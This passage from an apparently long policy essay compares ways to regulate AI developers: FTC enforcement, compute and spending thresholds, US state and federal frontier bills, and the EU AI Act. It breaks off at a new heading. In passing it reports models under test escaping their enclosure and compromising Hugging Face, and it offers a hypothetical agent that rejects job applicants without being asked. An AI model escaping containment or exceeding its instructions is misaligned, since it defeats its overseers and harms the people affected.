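Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2024 the FTC used this section against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing assistant could produce product reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering such a service. The commission cancelled the ban in December 2025, Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

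The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which the maker of a tool is liable for other people's deception: the maker supplies deceptive marketing material, the product is deceptive by nature, or the maker knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. Some of Rytr's users had generated thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deceit. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become chairman, objected in his 2024 dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers.

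For a general-purpose model with many honest uses, the order leaves a developer fairly safe unless it has reason to know what a particular customer is doing, which could discourage it from looking closely at its customers. If lawmakers want the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, they will probably have to require it by statute.

Yet Ferguson's FTC began investigating developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the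 design of its models, Curi reported.

So existing law applies to the companies that build models, and may even lead them to change the models. But a demand for documents comes before any lawsuit, and the FTC's powers fit some problems much better than others. A company that told customers its safeguards worked when it knew they did not would be an ordinary case of deception. The break-ins during testing would be harder to pursue. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped their enclosure and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Because those models had no customers yet, the FTC would have to link the incident to substantial consumer injury or to a misleading statement to win a case.

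Others are trying similar routes. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, calling its conduct an unfair business practice, and Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction over inadequate safety measures, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. In the most conventional of the three cases, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the FTC's demands for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

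How Section 5 is applied also depends on who enforces it. One commission saw a violation in the Rytr case and another saw none, although the statute was the same. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers towards undisclosed goals. This theory concerns the model's behaviour and goes well beyond false advertising. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in a comment to the agency that the policy exceeded the FTC's authority and violated the constitutional protection of speech (EFF, 2026).

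The claim that existing law is enough is fairly well supported for fraud and false marketing, but no one has yet used existing law to win a case over unsafe testing inside a company. Section 5 does not require developers to test a model before release or to report a break-in. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must report and repair incidents immediately, so even an administration that considers its powers sufficient has asked for more than consumer law requires. Ferguson shares Perault's suspicion of developers who ask for regulation, and has accused them of trying to frighten the public into building a "moat" against smaller rivals.

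### Newsom's two objections

In his message vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.

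Both complaints are that training cost is a poor measure of risk, and in some cases a law based on use would address both. It would treat a small model that helps run a power grid and a large one that answers questions about shoe sizes more sensibly. But a rule for hospitals, banks or power companies would not apply to a criminal who used a small model to design toxins. To deal with the danger Newsom described, the legislature would have to extend duties to the developers of small models, perhaps triggered by what a model can do. That would mean more regulation of models and of the start-ups that Perault wants to protect.

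Mowshowitz thought the first complaint insincere, because Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for small businesses. Mowshowitz also disputed the complaint about basic functions. SB 1047 dealt with whether a model was safe to release and did not regulate what customers later did with it. He and Dean Ball both warned that rules on uses would burden every business that deploys AI, which many of the bill's opponents had not considered.

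In his veto message, Newsom called for "proactive guardrails" and said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He added that the state might have to act without Congress, based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the computing threshold of the bill he had vetoed and applies regardless of where customers deploy the models.

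## The case for regulating the companies at the frontier

In July 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued against the kind of threshold it uses. Their proposed law would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, whatever models it has trained. Only spending on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, about as well as people or better, would count, so a carmaker could spend $2 billion on self-driving software without being covered. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they would also consider a trigger based on computing costs alone, or several tests combined. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

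American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise a bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like the bank, since its widely used models keep facing new attacks and need constant monitoring. The leading companies also change more slowly than their models, so legislators without technical training would find a company-level trigger easier to keep up to date.

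### What a compute threshold misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws routinely use proxies, but they argue that training computation is a poor proxy for danger and is getting worse. No research had found that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

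The next frontier model, OpenAI's o1, did not fit that plan. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, after using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train it to work through a problem before answering. It did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding, without the huge increase in training computation that many people had predicted. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models in the same subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding.

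Models of this kind also do better when they spend longer on a question. A model that reasons through 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 uses roughly a hundred times as much computation on the answer, and none of that counts towards a training threshold. The same model can therefore be more capable when its user buys more computing time.

Even the training total is harder to calculate than it used to be. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, about 99% of a model's training computation went into learning to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training, such as reinforcement learning, made up 10 to 20%. Developers also use existing models to produce artificial training data, and they restart runs that crash. If a developer spent 8.5 × 10^25 operations on text prediction, 1.2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 0.6 × 10^25 on producing artificial data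 (all invented figures), the total could be anywhere from 8.5 × 10^25 to 10.3 × 10^25, depending on what is counted.

without the artificial data = 8.5 × 10^25 + 1.2 × 10^25 = 9.7 × 10^25

with the artificial data = 9.7 × 10^25 + 0.6 × 10^25 = 1.03 × 10^26

Whether the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold depends on which of the two counts is used. Repeating 0.4 × 10^25 operations after a crash would also put it over the threshold, if the repeated operations were counted.

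The European Commission has ruled on some of these questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the questions can be answered, but expect American states to answer them differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not. They also expect developers to design training runs that end just below the threshold. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who drew lessons from expert workshops in 2023, had made the same point using an example from banking. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many people split large payments into smaller ones.

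Some of the questions may not have a good answer. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training never ends. If a covered model helps invent a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable successor with half the computation, the law may not cover the successor.

The 2026 evidence on which models exceed the threshold is hard to interpret. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Based on these figures, which are estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although it reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself and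 the federal government restricted access to it in June. Either Mythos took fewer than 10^26 operations, and the threshold misses one of the models that have worried officials most, or outsiders cannot tell how many it took. The second explanation seems more likely. If it is correct, the developer's own count decides who is covered, and the public has little means of checking it.

Computation is still a useful measure. Toner and Fist expected new abilities to appear first in the models that used the most computation. The company that built o1-mini also built much larger models, so a law could use one large training run to identify a company and then apply duties to everything the company does, as SB 53 partly does. The o1-mini example is mainly an argument against laws that cover only the models above the threshold.

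They also considered a trigger based directly on dangerous behaviour, such as a lasting tendency to deceive people. But researchers disagree about how to measure such behaviour, and it is likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for it, since finding it would bring them under the law.

### Dangers that no single model reveals

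Ball and Ramakrishnan give three hypothetical examples of risks that rules about individual models would miss.

- A developer discovers a powerful new training method and guards it badly. A foreign government steals the method and builds extremely capable models of its own, though nothing is wrong with any of the developer's models.
- A developer sets dozens or hundreds of small models to work in parallel on parts of one task. Each took too little computation to reach the threshold, and running more copies adds nothing to the training total.
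- A developer uses a powerful model inside the company to make money on the financial markets. The danger depends partly on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software connected to it.

The stolen method is the strongest example in favor of regulating companies. A legislature could hardly list the secrets that need protection, because the list itself might help a spy. The small models are a weaker example, since a rule about AI systems rather than single models could cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule on uses could deal with part of the risk in the trading example. They add a variation that is harder to address with such a rule, in which a developer has a very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that does. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

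Regulating the company would also avoid having to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a public report for each new release, but developers constantly fine-tune, combine and reconnect existing models. Requiring a report for every small change would be excessive, and a list of the changes that matter would soon be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require the company to report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. They would also require it to report big decisions as it makes them, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

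The proposal to regulate frontier companies doesn't specify how strict their duties should be. The lightest version would require only disclosure, and the heaviest would resemble nuclear regulation, with site licences and continuous inspection. An intermediate version might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

### Divided companies and cheap models

A company could try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already address this tactic. Banking regulators treat firms under common control as one, and American labour law has a similar test for an "integrated enterprise". A sudden division would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. This is a good answer for subsidiaries, but it would help less if two independent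 companies shared the work under a contract.

Measuring spending, too, requires some judgment about how much of an engineer's salary, or of the cost of a data centre that also serves customers, to count as advanced AI research. But accountants divide up costs like these every year, and a company spending far more than $1 billion would gain little from disputing the split.

A small developer with a dangerous model is a bigger problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was said to have built its R1 model for about $6 million, although CSIS notes that the full computing cost seems to have been much higher. A bill in Michigan, HB 4668, appears designed for such cases. It would apply to a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on computation for all its models over the previous 12 months. Low-cost models from small developers would therefore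 still not be covered, though many of those from large developers would be.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their proposal would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They argue that governments would still need to watch the frontier, because new kinds of risk will tend to appear there first, but they have no "very good answer" for everyone outside the frontier companies. If only a manageable number of firms could build dangerous systems, another company-level law might cover them. If not, a government could restrict who may possess or use such models, but they worry that this would threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which resembles the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Company-level regulation is therefore best suited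 to the period when few firms can build the most dangerous systems, and nobody knows how long that will last.

### How the laws combine the triggers

No American legislature has adopted a trigger based on spending alone. The states have followed California's SB 53 in combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computation, and cheaper ones made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). CSIS reports that the final version uses California's criteria.

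Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The three laws effectively set a national standard because frontier developers operate nationwide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

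| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, later amended | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Bill, sent to committee July 2026 |
| Model trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
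| Company test for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years: *large* = revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; *very large* = revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one | Yearly audit of compliance | Large: yearly audit of compliance. Very large: also a licensed verifier who judges whether safety measures are adequate |
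| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All four shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The yearly audit is the main thing Illinois added, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. California's legislators added an outside check to SB 53 and later removed it, and New York's did the same with their own bill after fierce opposition. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the fee to the result. The auditor examines the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The fines are small, though, with a maximum of $1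 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that must be audited, and $3 million for a later one.

The FRONTIER Act ties coverage only partly to research spending, although Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised it for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Spending determines how heavy a developer's duties are, but the bill doesn't cover a company that has never started to train a model above 10^26 operations, even if it spends $20 billion. Among companies that meet the compute test, the spending threshold for a large developer is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, which is lower than the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

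Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, strongly supports the bill but finds two gaps in it. The first is that the top tier covers only companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a research company that spent more than $10 billion but had no sales yet would escape it. The company would escape the middle tier too, since that also requires revenue above $50 million. King would make meeting either threshold sufficient. The second gap is that officials could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even if training became more efficient. King would let them do either, and would ideally also cover any model that scored high enough on tests chosen by the Commerce Department. If the government ran those tests, developers would have less opportunity to avoid bad results by not testing for them.

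These laws are still largely about models when judged against Ball and Ramakrishnan's three examples. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, but neither expressly extends this to secret training methods. Both define catastrophic risk through an incident involving a frontier model, so a hundred small models working together would not qualify unless one of them had passed 10^26 operations. The laws cover in-house trading better because both apply to internal use. But a fall in share values does not count towards the $1 billion of damage in either definition, so a trading model that wiped $100 billion off the stock market would not meet either definition on that basis alone.

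The two also differ in which incidents a developer must report. Under the Illinois text, a developer must report a loss of control over a model, or a theft of its weights, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. When OpenAI's models escaped their test enclosure in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt. If the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape under the federal bill but not under the Illinois one.

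### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act differs most from the state laws in requiring a check on whether a company's safety measures are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private "independent verification organizations", and each very large developer would have to hire one. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain the tests and methods it will use.

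Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it sends its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any weakness, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would make rules on when corrections are required. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

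King expects competition to produce good verifiers, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But developers choose their own verifiers and may also prefer lenient ones. The bill's main protection against this is to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. The threat of lawsuits would add little protection, since victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

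The standard may be harder to apply than the procedure. Under it, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic. There is no accepted method for doing this, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could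 then go to court. ARI's blueprint is stricter with the government, with a 72-hour limit.

The bill's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, far more than any penalty in Illinois. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also stop states from adding some frontier safety rules of their own.

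While the bill is pending, the White House has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

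These commitments apply to whole companies, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, and they need no trigger because the companies chose to join. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them. A company that later dismissed its auditor would break its promise but not necessarily the law, although the FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception.

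## The case for regulating both layers, as the EU AI Act does

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for developers of general-purpose models and another for businesses that supply or use AI for sensitive purposes. The American frontier laws and the White House commitments don't apply to employers and other deployers.

The argument for this arrangement is that each business should answer for what it knows and controls. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) likewise divides duties among developers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, based on principles such as control, foreseeability and benefit.

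### How a law on uses acquired rules on models

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 classified AI by purpose. It would have banned a few practices, put strict requirements on sensitive uses such as hiring, and left most other AI alone. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single purpose.

EU governments were already working on rules for general-purpose models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT made the question urgent and is usually credited with prompting these rules. The Council, which represents those governments, wanted developers to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler (2022) criticised this plan in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, arguing that a developer can improve a model in general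 but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased when customers use it to search legal documents, grade essays or detect abusive speech.

Engler proposed that a developer who wants to sell a model for high-risk uses should have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. With its own copy, a buyer could test the model without limit, remove parts or alter it, whereas paying for each request to the developer's servers gives it a reason to test as little as possible. The buyer would then carry all the legal responsibility, and regulators would deal with only one company.

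This is an unusually simple way to decide who carries the duty, but Engler admitted that it would do nothing about people who use models to make deepfakes or disinformation, and would probably make those harms slightly worse by putting more copies of the models into circulation. It has also become harder to defend, because legislators now expect frontier developers to guard their weights against theft, which is hard to reconcile with sending a copy to every firm that sells hiring software.

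The rules on models came close to failing in November 2023, while the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text. Spain, which then chaired the Council, favoured stricter requirements for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy objected under pressure from their own AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) describes.

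The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties on models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The three governments got part of what they wanted. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking the model duties in the first year those duties applied.

### What each layer requires

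The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Because these are duties to document and disclose, a provider could meet all four with a dangerous model.

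The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers a model's wide reach as well as serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. On paper, this goes further than SB 53, under which developers write their own safety plans.

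The other layer applies regardless of the model's size. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. The system's provider must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and establish before sale that the system meets the requirements. The deployer has fewer duties, which concern how it uses the system.

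### The hiring tool under the Act

The developer in the hiring example has both the general duties and the safety duties because its model is above the European threshold. Publishing the weights does not exempt it from either.

The start-up changed the model too little to become a model provider, but it sells a tool that ranks applicants, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. The start-up is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and has to establish that its tool complies before selling it, but it does not need an outside inspector to agree. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only listed use for which an outside body may have to make the assessment. A start-up that wants to launch next month will assess its own product,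 which is a weak point in the protection of applicants.

The employer, as deployer, must use the tool according to the start-up's instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at the workplace. An applicant rejected on the basis of the ranking may have a right to a clear explanation of the tool's part in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to *Deployer obligations* from the Austrian regulator RTR. How well the employer can explain these depends on what the start-up told it, and partly on what the developer told the start-up.

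### When a business changes the purpose

If there is no start-up, the employer might instead instruct a general office chatbot it already pays for to rank applicants, even though the chatbot's provider never intended it for recruitment. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. The employer would then have to manage the risks of software it did not build and cannot inspect, write the technical documentation and assess whether the software complies.

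To make this possible, the chatbot's original provider has to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus specified how, and the European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current wording. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The Omnibus also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. This partly meets Engler's proposal, since the new provider gets access for testing but no copy of the model.

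But the original provider does not have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give providers another reason to write such a sentence. They base a system's intended purpose on its instructions, marketing, contracts and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose is "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", as quoted in *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may be hard to rebut.

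Together, these two rules give a chatbot company a strong reason to exclude recruitment from its permitted uses. The company avoids the duties of a high-risk provider and need not help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer must then meet all the duties without the company's information. This may be fair to an employer who broke the terms, but it does not better protect the rejected applicant. An exclusion with exceptions would be harder to judge. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* discusses a hypothetical in which OpenAI bans CV screening with ChatGPT for everyone except a few high-value clients. Either all of ChatGPT would become high-risk, or only the service those clients use.

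### Who supervises whom

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems and can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code. Each member state had to appoint at least one such authority by 2 August 2025. But in April 2026, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those were awaiting a final decision. The other countries may still have appointed an authority, but a job applicant there could not have used the list to find out where to complain.

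This split becomes awkward when one company supplies both the model and the system. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising such systems, and extends this to cases where the two suppliers belong to the same corporate group. The European Commission's *Article 75* sets out the exceptions:

- AI in regulated products, such as medical devices;
- AI in critical infrastructure;
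- AI for the administration of justice;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

The Office is also solely responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Recruitment is not among the exceptions. If the developer in the example sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, whereas a national authority would supervise an identical tool sold by the start-up. The employer would answer to the national authority in both cases, unless it belonged to the developer's group. So an applicant in Lyon who suspected the developer's tool was biased could complain to a French authority. That authority could investigate the employer but would have to ask the AI Office to investigate the tool, and the Office would then have four months to say whether it intended to act.

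The start-up's tool raises the opposite problem, because the national authority may need facts about a model it does not supervise. If it cannot get them after every reasonable effort, it can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This is the main link between the two sets of supervisors, and it depends heavily on the Office's judgement of what is relevant to the national authority's investigation.

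Having one office oversee both the model and the product helps because a fault in a chatbot may come from its weights, prompts or filters, and the Office can examine all of them. It also gives the Office much more work. Under the Omnibus, the Office should have adequate resources, including enough permanent expert staff, but its funding depends on the EU's normal budget procedure.

### One layer waits

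The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Much commentary from before that summer gives the old dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
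| Duties on providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties to disclose AI interactions and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Same model duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
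| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the rule on changed purpose is delayed too. In 2026, an employer that instructs a chatbot to rank job applicants does not yet become a provider with duties under the high-risk rules.

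The official reasons for the delay, that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, are reasonable. Without standards, a start-up would have to guess how much bias testing is enough, and without a working authority nobody would check. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards and guidance were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, so late standards can no longer postpone the law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) is more critical of the delay. She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes were mostly cosmetic, and that the EU only bought itself time.

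The delay may also matter long after December 2027, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that lawfully selling or putting into service one unit of the same type and model is enough to qualify. If the start-up sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software changes often, and replacing the base model would presumably count as a significant design change. Still, the exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old product unchanged, even if its rankings are biased.

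The EU AI Act began as regulation of uses, but its rules for models are now the most fully in force. Developers of frontier models already have safety duties, and the Commission can fine them for violations. These duties do not depend on the high-risk rules, so the delay to those rules hardly affects protection against the worst misuse of a frontier model.

Job applicants lose much more. The developer must already give the start-up information about the model, but the Act does not yet require the start-up to use that information to test its rankings. Discrimination and data protection law still protect applicants, and the Act's bans on certain practices also apply. Until the end of 2027, though, the Act will do little about an ordinary hiring tool that is biased against older women.

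### Double burdens and gaps

Most companies have only one set of paperwork under two-layer regulation, though companies complain that it means two. The start-up does not have to evaluate the base model for systemic risk, and the developer does not have to test how the start-up ranks applicants. A company that does both jobs has both sets of duties. It can't avoid the model duties by keeping the model for its own products, because putting the model into one of them normally counts as placing it on the market, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. But a company able to train such a model can probably afford two sets of documents, and after the Omnibus it will often have a single supervisor for both.

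The duplication that legislators tried to remove in 2026 was between the AI Act and other product laws. Manufacturers of AI-equipped machinery faced both the Act and an older law on machine safety, so the Omnibus moved most of the requirements for such machines into the machinery rules. It also lets the Commission limit parts of the Act where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and allows small companies to use simpler documentation. It left model providers' core duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. This suggests that having rules for models as well as uses was not the main source of the burden, though it doesn't refute Raposo's main complaint, that the high-risk rules aren't worth their cost.

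Gaps between the layers are a more serious objection. The start-up might find that its tool ranks women lower because of something the base model learned in training. It must not sell a tool that fails the requirements, but it may not be able to retrain the base model. The developer could fix the model for every customer at once, but if its documentation is accurate, the model rules do not require it to do so unless the bias is serious and widespread enough to count as a systemic risk. The start-up can add its own correction, switch to another model or give up. If thousands of businesses use the same model, each faces that choice separately.

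Agents create another gap because much of the high-risk layer depends on a provider or deployer choosing a purpose in advance. CERRE, a Brussels think tank that receives industry funding, says it can be hard to determine the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems. For example, a manager might ask an agent to clear a crowded inbox, and the agent might decide on its own to sort forty job applications and draft polite refusals to thirty of them, even though nobody marketed it for recruitment and the manager never asked for a ranking. According to CERRE, the AI Office is preparing guidelines on how to divide responsibility in such supply chains. The Office will have to decide whether the manager's employer has changed the agent's purpose, or whether the agent's provider should have foreseen this use.

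## What the regulation of earlier technologies shows

Both sides in the argument over AI rules appeal to history, but most of their comparisons leave out part of the legal record. Opponents of duties on developers compare models to hammers, electric motors and internet protocols. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that people take legal liability for granted in nearly every other industry, from cars to aircraft to medicine.

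### Hammers

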